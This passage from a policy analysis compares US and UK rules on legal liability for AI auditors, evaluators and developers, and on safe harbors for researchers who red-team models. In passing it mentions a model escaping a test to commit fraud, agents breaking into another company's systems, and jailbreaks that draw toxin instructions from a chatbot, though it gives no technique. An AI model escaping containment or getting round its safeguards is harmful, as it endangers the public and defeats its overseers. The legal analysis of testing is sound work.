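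Newsom's veto gives little indication of whether he objected to any of this. His main criticism was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

### New York's first RAISE bill left the auditor's penalty unclear

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a similar audit requirement. The early text, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had to work "consistent with best practices", with no state regulations defining those practices.

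The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation of the section containing this duty, and $30 million for each later one. The bill did not specify who would pay, and the same section contained the developer's duties, so the attorney general could have argued that a careless auditor owed the penalty too. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require recklessness or intent.

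A court might well have rejected this argument. Almost everything else in the section concerned developers, and $10 million would be a strange penalty for an auditor that might earn a few hundred thousand dollars from the work. But a lawyer would have had to warn an auditor about the risk, and an insurer might have charged for it. New York's bill also had the same contract clause as SB 1047, so an auditor could not safely have relied on a liability cap, and the bill preserved other legal remedies.

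New York later dropped the audit requirement, for reasons that are unclear. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York law.

### Why did California drop its audit clauses?

An earlier version of California's SB 53, which became the state's main law on frontier AI safety in 2025, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The results would have gone to the attorney general. The final law omitted the audit requirement.

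Three other California bills, two on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care, lost similar clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the main obstacle was the state's lack of settled rules on who could conduct an audit, which standards applied, and how to hold auditors accountable, rather than low interest in audits.

The committee based that explanation largely on a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three other associations opposing an early version of AB 1405. The letter shows what the industry objected to, but it is weak evidence of why legislators changed SB 53. The committee was also analyzing SB 813, a bill to create auditing standards, so it had a reason to emphasize the lack of them. Some developers may not have wanted to pay for audits or give outsiders access to their secrets.

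The associations wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, whereas a safe harbor would limit auditors' liability. They also wanted auditors to be certified and bound by confidentiality, and they wanted clear standards that companies, shareholders, the public and courts could use to judge and rely on audit reports. They said AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for both audits and auditors.

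There is a good case for holding auditors liable. A developer that must hire an auditor and publish the results needs some remedy if the auditor leaks secrets or gets the facts wrong. Doctors, engineers and accountants can be sued for careless work, and AI auditors who want the same trust should expect similar treatment. If companies can also use a favorable audit in their defense, as some proposals allow, the public has even more reason to want auditors to be careful.

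But if the associations were right that the field had no standards, a jury would have little basis for judging whether an auditor had taken enough care, which is a reason to write standards before increasing auditors' liability. The letter also did not specify what the "legal consequences" should be. A state could take away a careless auditor's license, fine it, or let injured people sue it. A small nonprofit would lose some revenue during a one-year suspension, but a single verdict for 40 victims could close it.

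The associations represent the companies that auditors would examine, so they have an interest in making auditors answerable to developers. Lawmakers could still accept the part of their argument about standards and discipline without exposing auditors to unlimited damages for a false alarm. Not all developers oppose audits. The Assembly committee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill.

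### California's new registry disciplines auditors without protecting them

AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, addresses much of the associations' letter. He signed SB 813 the same day, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the outlet that a system like this would be the first step toward more required or expected audits.

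AB 1405 requires the state to create a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The bill does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

An ordinary capability evaluation probably falls outside that definition, because it tests the model rather than the developer's controls. A review of the developer's safeguards is a closer case, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. An evaluator that checks whether a safeguard works as described in the framework may therefore be assessing a control that state law requires. Evaluators that do this work would be wise to register.

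Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They cannot audit their own work or anything in which they have an interest that would compromise their independence. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the skills to do it.

Other requirements would affect a lawsuit. Each report must disclose the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence. An auditor that never received the developer's test records could protect itself by saying so. But it must also sign a statement that it followed the law's requirements and keep documents supporting its results for 10 years, which a victim's lawyer could examine. An auditor also may not retaliate against an employee who reports its violations to the state. The FRONTIER Act has no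 similar protection for employees.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general or another authority. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. Removal doesn't require proof of recklessness or intent, so a careless auditor could lose its right to sell covered audits in California. Accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead.

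AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. But California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and violating AB 1405 would probably count as one. A client that lost money because of the violation might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though it could recover only what it had paid, not its other losses.

AB 1405 neither creates nor bars private lawsuits. An injured person could still sue an auditor for negligence, and the auditor's violation of AB 1405 might help the case, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. To get that presumption, the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the registry exists to protect people from dangerous AI, and not only to protect the businesses that buy audits.

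An earlier version of AB 1405 would have prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information in most circumstances, as the associations wanted, but the final law has no such rule. Accountants have their own professional duty of confidentiality, but with other auditors, developers will have to rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law.

### How the state texts compare

| Law or bill | Does it require an audit? | What standard binds the auditor? | Can the state punish the auditor? | Does it protect the auditor from lawsuits? |
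|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | No, the fines apply only to developers | No. It creates no new private claim but preserves existing ones |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes, every year from 2026 | Best practices and state regulations | Yes, with fines for intentional or reckless violations | No. It preserves existing claims |
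| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | No, although an earlier version did | None | No | No |
| New York's early RAISE bill, before the state dropped the audit | Yes, every year | Best practices | Possibly, because the penalty clause does not name who pays | No. It preserves existing claims |
| California AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Widely recognized industry standards, where available | Yes, by removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | No. It neither creates nor bars private suits |

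## Should the protection go to the evaluator or the developer?

The FRONTIER Act would protect an evaluator from lawsuits over its own work. Other proposals would protect a developer because an evaluator approved its model. The two are easy to confuse because lawmakers and journalists describe both as legal protection tied to independent testing, but they have nearly opposite effects on an injured person. A statute that protects the evaluator still lets her sue the developer, which built the model and usually has far more money. Under one that protects the developer, she may have only the evaluator left to sue.

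The best-known plan to protect developers came from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI. It led to California's SB 813, which lost its liability protection before it became law.

### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. While the developer remained certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for negligence or other torts. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

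The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. If the private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

In the toxin example, Ball's proposal would protect the developer because the attacker was a customer who misused the model. It would not protect a developer whose own model escaped from a test and committed fraud. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

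Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. But a phone company only carries the call, whereas an attacker may learn from a model how to make a toxin. The safeguards Ball lists also weaken the comparison. They include monitoring for illicit requests and resisting users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and he writes that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for such tasks. If nobody else can do this work, there is a good case for holding the developer liable when it does the work badly.

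Ball's better argument is that legal protection would give developers a reason to join his voluntary plan, which would hold them to a higher standard of care than the law already requires. He also wants several licensed bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because he doubts that a single regulator could keep up with AI.

Competition could also reward the most lenient body. To prevent this, all of a body's clients lose protection if it loses its license, which gives developers a reason to avoid a body that might lose its license. But this rule could make the government reluctant to revoke a license. If one body had certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its license would expose all four to lawsuits at once, including any that had followed the rules. The government could instead require each body to post a bond that it would forfeit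 for careless certifications, which would also provide some compensation for victims.

Ball would consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse for evaluators. The difference makes sense if the aim is to keep someone liable who can pay, since a large developer might survive a billion-dollar judgment.

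### SB 813 began with a much broader defense

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. In March, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan that resembled Ball's. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

A California bill would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

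This defense went well beyond Ball's proposal. It would have covered a model that failed on its own as well as misuse by customers. It protected reckless and grossly negligent defendants, whom Ball would have left exposed to liability. It also covered AI applications in general, whereas Ball excluded physical systems such as self-driving cars and drones.

The wording did not limit the defense to developers, and the committee read it as protecting "any party". An MRO that carelessly certified a model could apparently have used its own certificate to defeat the victims' claim. The committee noted that the only consequence for an MRO, however bad its conduct, would be losing its designation.

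The committee gave the example of a company that puts self-driving cars on the road with certified software, even though it has noticed serious safety problems. A car kills a pedestrian, and her family can sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee also thought that companies would be better off not looking for dangers in certified products, because what they found could be used to prove intent.

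Both industry and consumer groups opposed the bill, for different reasons:

- Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected to the defense itself. Courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, it argued, and victims should not lose their rights if an MRO's standards were poor.
- Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, warned that a developer could cut corners recklessly. They imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would stay protected even if the attorney general had begun to remove the MRO's designation.
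- The California Chamber of Commerce called terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" unclear. It also thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to designate MROs.
- TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies and worried that MROs would leave out industry's views.

Fathom's interest in the bill was also open to question, since it told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as MROs. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged caution about deciding too early who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort.

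The committee's strongest examples count against the bill more than against Ball's idea, since he would have excluded self-driving cars and drones. The committee's criticism of competing certifiers applies to both proposals. An MRO may win clients by lowering its standards, and the attorney general may not have the staff to notice.

### The defense became a weak presumption

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Only developers could have used it. A company that deployed a certified model would have had no special protection, and neither would the MRO that certified it.

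The presumption was weak because, under the amended text, a victim could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the toxin example, a victim could probably have done so with evidence that the developer knew the model had scored just under the threshold and released it without asking for a retest.

The amendments also made MROs certify specific models and applications instead of companies. Ball prefers to regulate the company because developers update their models almost weekly. Under SB 813, a victim and a developer might have argued over whether the certificate covered the version that caused the harm.

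The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10–0 in April 2025. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 a day. The concern about complexity is easier to understand, because a presumption in the developer's favor gives victims no new reason to sue. The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, according to BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service, and it advanced no further that year.

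### Why did the protection disappear?

In October 2025, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said a refined bill would change the type of legal protection companies received (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). But when McNerney amended the bill on January 5, 2026, he removed the presumption and offered developers nothing in its place. The new text created a state commission to designate certifiers, which it renamed independent verification organizations.

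Neither the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) nor the Assembly's later analysis explains the change. The most likely reason is that the protection had drawn strong opposition without winning the support of the industry it was meant to attract. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed the bill even when it offered developers a nearly complete defense. Removing the presumption also removed the main reason to expect higher court costs, which may have helped the bill in the Appropriations Committee. The committee approved the new version 5 to 2, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7.

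The later lists of opponents fit this explanation. The Senate analysis of January 2026 still listed the Consumer Attorneys and the advocacy groups as opponents, but it may have carried over older positions. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only business groups in opposition. TechNet complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives", which was a fair criticism because the system was voluntary and the bill's author had just removed its main incentive. But TechNet had also opposed the version with the incentive.

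The sentence about lawsuits in the final law came from amendments that the Assembly committee proposed in July 2026. The committee attributed the amendments to feedback from interested groups but did not name the group that had asked for this sentence. The table shows the changes.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct | Apparently any defendant, including the certifier |
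| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer |
| January 2026 | None stated | Nobody |
| July 2026 amendments | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side |

### What does "relevant to, but not conclusive of" mean?

The final text of SB 813 covers lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. In those cases, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the jury a favorable audit and still be found negligent. A victim can also use an audit, for example to show that the developer never fixed a weakness the auditor had reported.

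This probably changes little, because a California judge would normally have let the jury hear about such an audit anyway. The Consumer Attorneys had made much the same point against the original defense. The law therefore ended up close to the position of the protection's strongest opponents. It mainly helps victims by preventing a developer from arguing that state policy makes a clean audit conclusive.

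The clause will also take time to have any effect. The Government Operations Agency, which replaced the proposed commission, has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs. The law requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards rather than write its own, so the parties to a lawsuit may dispute which standards count.

IVOs get no immunity. The agency must create procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for problems such as misrepresentations, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. The audit clause would not help an IVO that victims sued over a wrongful clearance, because the IVO did not develop, modify or use the model that injured them. The clause could apply to an evaluator whose test escaped into a hospital's network, since that evaluator was using the model.

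Developers do not have to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary. Without legal protection, a developer's main reason to participate is that customers, insurers and government buyers may trust an independent assessment. Freedman argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the system gives companies a credible way to show that their safeguards work. The Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that trust might be enough of a reward. California's system will now test this, although the result will be hard to interpret if other states or large customers start requiring audits.

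### Protection in exchange for published documents

Other bills would protect developers without requiring an evaluator's approval. The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, concerns AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would protect the developer from civil claims over a model's errors if the developer published documents describing the model, its limitations and its intended behavior, and kept them up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

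Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by a mistaken diagnosis could still sue the doctor who relied on the model. That makes the bill easier to defend than general immunity for developers, because a licensed professional, who usually has insurance, stands between the model and the patient. The bill would not affect the toxin victims, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client.

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have applied to much larger disasters. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if the developer had published its safety and transparency documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The 40 victims in the example could still have sued for ordinary negligence, but they would have lost that right if the same carelessness had killed or seriously injured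 100 people. SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois did enact, has no such protection.

The weakness of this approach is that publishing a report does not make the report accurate or the model safe. A developer could meet a disclosure condition with a report that openly describes poor safeguards. If a report repeated an evaluator's mistaken clearance of a model, the developer would be protected but the evaluator would not.

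Disclosure has advantages over certification. A judge can usually check whether a document was on a website, which is much easier than deciding whether a company exercised "heightened care". Disclosure also avoids making legal protection depend on a private certifier's approval. Lawmakers could get these benefits by requiring disclosure, as California already does for large frontier developers, without offering immunity in return.

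The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has published model bills that would increase developers' liability. This could make protection for evaluators easier to justify, because victims would have a stronger claim against the company most able to pay. But it could also lead developers to demand broader indemnities from evaluators, so a statute meant to raise developers' liability and also help evaluators would need to limit those indemnities.

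### One claimant, four combinations

Suppose one of the 40 toxin victims is a bus driver who can no longer work. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $750,000, and the other victims have similar losses, for a total of $30 million. The attacker has no money. The evaluator can pay $4 million, including its insurance, and the developer can pay the full $30 million.

Suppose a jury finds both companies careless and assigns 25% of the fault to the evaluator, for using an obsolete test and skipping a retest, and 75% to the developer, for releasing the model despite the close score. In some states, the driver could collect her whole loss from either company, while in others each would owe only its share. In the table, "protected" means the driver cannot recover for carelessness.

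| Who is protected? | Proposal with a similar effect | She receives, if either company owes the whole loss | She receives, if each company owes only its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | SB 813 as signed | $750,000 | $662,500 |
| Only the evaluator | The FRONTIER Act, for larger attacks | $750,000 | $562,500 |
| Only the developer | Ball's proposal, if the developer was not grossly negligent | $100,000 | $100,000 |
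| Both | SB 813 in March 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |

Where each company owes only its share, the evaluator would owe the driver $187,500 but could pay only $100,000, which is its $4 million divided among 40 victims. Protecting the evaluator therefore costs her at most $100,000, while protecting the developer costs her at least $562,500. Some states might not let the jury assign any fault to an immune evaluator. The developer would then owe her the full $750,000, and protecting the evaluator would cost her nothing.

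Protecting only the developer is also bad for the evaluator. All 40 victims would have reason to sue the evaluator, and it could not make the developer share the cost unless their contract said so. The evaluator's approval would become much more valuable to the developer. If a developer faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment, a certificate that removes the risk is worth about $10 million, or 50 times the $200,000 fee in the earlier example. The developer would have a strong reason to look for an evaluator likely to approve.

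The best objection to protecting only the evaluator is that the table covers only cases where the developer was careless too. If the evaluator hid the close score and the developer reasonably relied on what looked like a thorough clearance, a jury might find that the developer had done nothing wrong. If the evaluator's immunity also covered hiding the score, the driver would receive nothing, even though no statute protected the developer.

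Lawmakers could make the developer liable for an evaluator's mistakes as if the developer had made them. The developer chose to release the model and profits from it, and it can spread the cost across its customers. It would also have a reason to hire an evaluator that finds problems rather than one that merely offers a favorable report. But a developer might then insist on more control over the evaluation, which would threaten the evaluator's independence. Holding the developer liable would also seem unfair if the government had chosen the evaluator.

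Congress and a state could accidentally create the worst combination, in which victims can sue neither the evaluator nor the developer for negligence. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators under federal law while leaving most claims against developers to the states. If a state then passed a bill like SB 3444, and an attack there seriously injured 150 people, federal law would bar negligence claims against the evaluator and state law would bar them against the developer. Congress could prevent this by making the evaluator's immunity apply only where state law still allows victims to sue the developer for negligence.

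## Would researchers who test models uninvited be protected?

The protections described so far cover evaluators that a developer hires or a government licenses. Many academics and journalists test models without a contract or a license, by opening an ordinary account on a public service and trying to make the model misbehave.

Suppose a university biologist pays $20 a month for a chatbot and finds a prompt that gets it to explain how to make a toxin. Victims of a later attack would have little reason to sue her, because the developer had already released the model and did not rely on her work. She has more to fear from the developer, which may not want her to publish, and in some cases from prosecutors.

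### What could happen to her

The most likely penalty for a researcher who tests a model uninvited is losing her account. When she signed up, she accepted terms of service that probably prohibit what she did. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or why. The case it describes involves a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation.

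The developer can ban the biologist without suing her, so a law that only limits liability would not prevent a ban. The developer could also sue her for breach of contract, but it would struggle to prove that her questions cost it much money.

A more serious threat is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access, and allows prosecutions and civil suits. The Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money, against his department's rules, had not exceeded his authorized access because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a researcher who breaks the terms of an account she is entitled to use probably has not exceeded authorized access either.

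Her legal position gets worse if the developer bans her and she opens another account under a different name. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A company that sues under the CFAA usually must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but it can count the cost of investigating the intrusion.

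Journalists have a similar concern. Longpre and colleagues note that when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking, but other newsrooms could reasonably take the allegation as a warning.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. A developer could argue that its safety filter is such a control and that the biologist's wording bypassed it. The argument looks weak, because her prompt got the model to answer a question but did not give her access to its code. If a court accepted it, though, she could owe statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, or $20,000 to $250,000 for 100 successful prompts. Criminal liability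 requires a willful violation for profit, which excludes most academics.

Some tests are legally risky because of what they produce. Reading a chatbot's answer about toxins is generally not a crime in the United States, but generating a sexual image of a child can be, whatever the tester's purpose, and a developer's promise cannot change that.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who report flaws responsibly, and from a 2022 proposal to protect researchers who study social media.

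Under the first commitment, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and make no claim under the DMCA. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company cannot bind prosecutors, but its authorization would make a CFAA prosecution harder, because the crime requires a lack of authorization.

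The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, arrange independent review of applications for access, and offer an appeal to anyone it suspended. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Without this commitment, the biologist would be safe from a lawsuit but might not be able to finish her tests.

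In return for protection, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Anyone who followed these rules would qualify, with or without credentials, and a court could later decide whether they had followed them. Meta and Anthropic, by contrast, had reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, which gives little assurance to someone about to publish results that embarrass the company.

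One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that attackers would gain nothing, because anyone who broke the law or the rules would lose the protection afterward. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for accounts, because when someone asks a chatbot for toxin instructions, the company has to decide immediately whether to answer and cannot wait for a court to determine who was asking. Universities could help by vouching for researchers, but that would bring back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to remove.

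In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The memo reported that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill, includes a safe harbor for social media research, and the memo recommended extending it to generative AI. It also asked Congress to expand a Defense Department program that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI models, so that it would cover unsafe behavior too.

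The memo includes draft text for the rewards program but none for the safe harbor, so it leaves open who would decide whether research was done in good faith. Its claim that safety testing creates no additional safety risks is too strong, because attackers can use a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) until the developer blocks it.

### What companies have promised since

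Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear.

Other promises have stayed closer to traditional security. IBM's February 2025 policy protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025). A hacker who finds a way to read other customers' conversations has clearly found such a flaw, but it is much less clear that the biologist has, because the chatbot worked as built and gave a dangerous answer.

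HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs for reporting flaws, tried to close this gap in January with a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the framework was meant to build on earlier protections for security researchers. It is meant to cover AI safety as well as security, including unexpected outputs. But it only helps researchers who test models from companies that adopt it.

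A shared standard could still make disputes easier to settle. Under HackerOne's older security policy, a company and a researcher who disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith should look to common practice in the field. That is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but AI safety research has fewer established practices to consult than security research does.

### The Justice Department and the Copyright Office

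In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. Protection therefore depends on what a researcher did as well as what she believed.

The definition has the same gap as IBM's, and Longpre and colleagues had to broaden it to cover other unwanted behavior. The biologist may get more help from another part of the policy, under which breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

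The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or stop a developer from suing. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as building on the policy, which suggests that the policy was still in place in 2026. But the department could withdraw it without asking Congress.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions from section 1201 of U.S. copyright law, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. Klyman and colleagues reported that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request.

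The Librarian rejected the proposed exemption in October 2024. The Register had concluded that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. She suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. Her reasoning still makes it harder to argue that ordinary jailbreaking violates the DMCA, though a court would not have to agree with her.

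The Librarian did renew an older exemption for good-faith security research. It covers software on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner has given permission. A commercial chatbot runs on the developer's servers, so the biologist would need the developer's permission. She could avoid most of these problems by testing a model she can download and run herself, but developers of the most capable models generally do not allow that. The current exemptions last until October 2027, when the next round is due to conclude.

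### Britain's defense for authorized testers

The UK has gone further for tests of whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images. Creating or possessing such images is a crime there even if a computer generated them, so an organization that ran these tests risked committing that crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed.

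The government announced a solution in November 2025, as an amendment to a crime bill. The bill already let ministers authorize tests of tools built to generate child abuse images. The amendment extended this power to other technology, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The amendment became law on April 29, 2026, as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Section 111 of the act lets a minister make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to a list of offenses. The defense would cover testing whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used that way. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorization, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. They could also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at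 source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The defense does not exist yet. Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers make regulations, and none appear to have been published by early December. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve them. Until then, a tester that generates an illegal image can still be prosecuted.

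The defense would also be narrow, because the listed offenses concern obscene, abusive and intimate material and do not include those under the UK's anti-hacking law. An authorized charity that got around an account ban to finish a test could still be breaking that law, and section 111 would not stop a developer from enforcing its terms of service.

Most importantly, the defense would depend on who the tester is, whereas Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who follows the rules. An unauthorized academic who ran the same test as carefully as the Internet Watch Foundation would have no defense under section 111. The British approach makes sense for these images, because creating them is itself harmful and anyone caught with a collection could claim to be a researcher. It would be harder to justify for the biologist, who does no comparable harm by asking questions and keeping the answers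 confidential.

### Would a license help?

The proposals to license evaluators would not protect uninvited researchers. An individual academic would be very unlikely to meet the FRONTIER Act's conditions for a license. Even if she got one, a developer could still close her account or sue her for violating its terms of service, because the act's immunity concerns catastrophes. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 do not protect any evaluators from lawsuits.

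| Risk to an uninvited researcher in the US | Who can act against her | What protects her now |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The developer | Only the developer's own policies |
| Breach of contract | The developer | A company safe harbor, if it covers safety research |
| Anti-hacking law | The developer, or federal and state prosecutors | The Van Buren ruling, the developer's authorization and, for federal charges, the Justice Department's policy |
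| Section 1201 | The developer, or prosecutors if she acted for profit | An exemption for some security research |
| Illegal images | Prosecutors | Nothing specific to AI testing |

Congress could help these researchers without granting immunity like the FRONTIER Act's. It could void contract terms that ban good-faith safety research on public models, much as a 2016 law voids terms that ban honest customer reviews. It could also state that such research is not unauthorized access. Neither change would take away a victim's right to sue, so the main objection to immunity would not apply.

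Account bans would be harder to address. Few legislators would want to force a company to keep answering a stranger's questions about toxins. They could more easily require companies to explain suspensions and offer an independent appeal, as Longpre and colleagues proposed.

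## Which procedures would a protected evaluator have to follow?

Many safe harbors protect people who follow an approved procedure, so they work only if one exists. By late 2026, US authorities had issued drafts and voluntary advice on AI testing, but no final public procedure for deciding whether a model's biological, cyber or loss-of-control capabilities are dangerous. Lawmakers would have to decide who writes such procedures and how much legal weight to give an evaluator's compliance with them.

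### Who would write them?

A government agency could write the procedures itself. That would give judges a fixed text to apply, as the 2015 cybersecurity law does, but the agency would be slow to change it. Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She points out that to revise binding rules, an agency has to publish the change, take comments and give reasons.

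Agencies can usually issue recommendations without that process. The FRONTIER Act's rule on willful misconduct covers recommendations as well as regulations, so the government could update an evaluator's duties quickly. But the public might then have no say in a change that affects whether victims can sue.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on the plan that each evaluator submits with its license application. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, likes this approach because it doesn't freeze one testing method into law and lets competing evaluators improve theirs. But an evaluator that drafts the standard for its own conduct has a reason to promise little. A plan that says only that staff will "consider" a retest after a close score would be hard to violate. Officials would have to catch such wording in every application, and they would need to know as much about testing as the applicants do.

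Illinois chose professional custom, in the form of "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, a professional board maintains detailed "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors have no such board. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Until such a clearinghouse or something like it exists, an evaluator that relies on custom will need expert witnesses to prove what the custom is.

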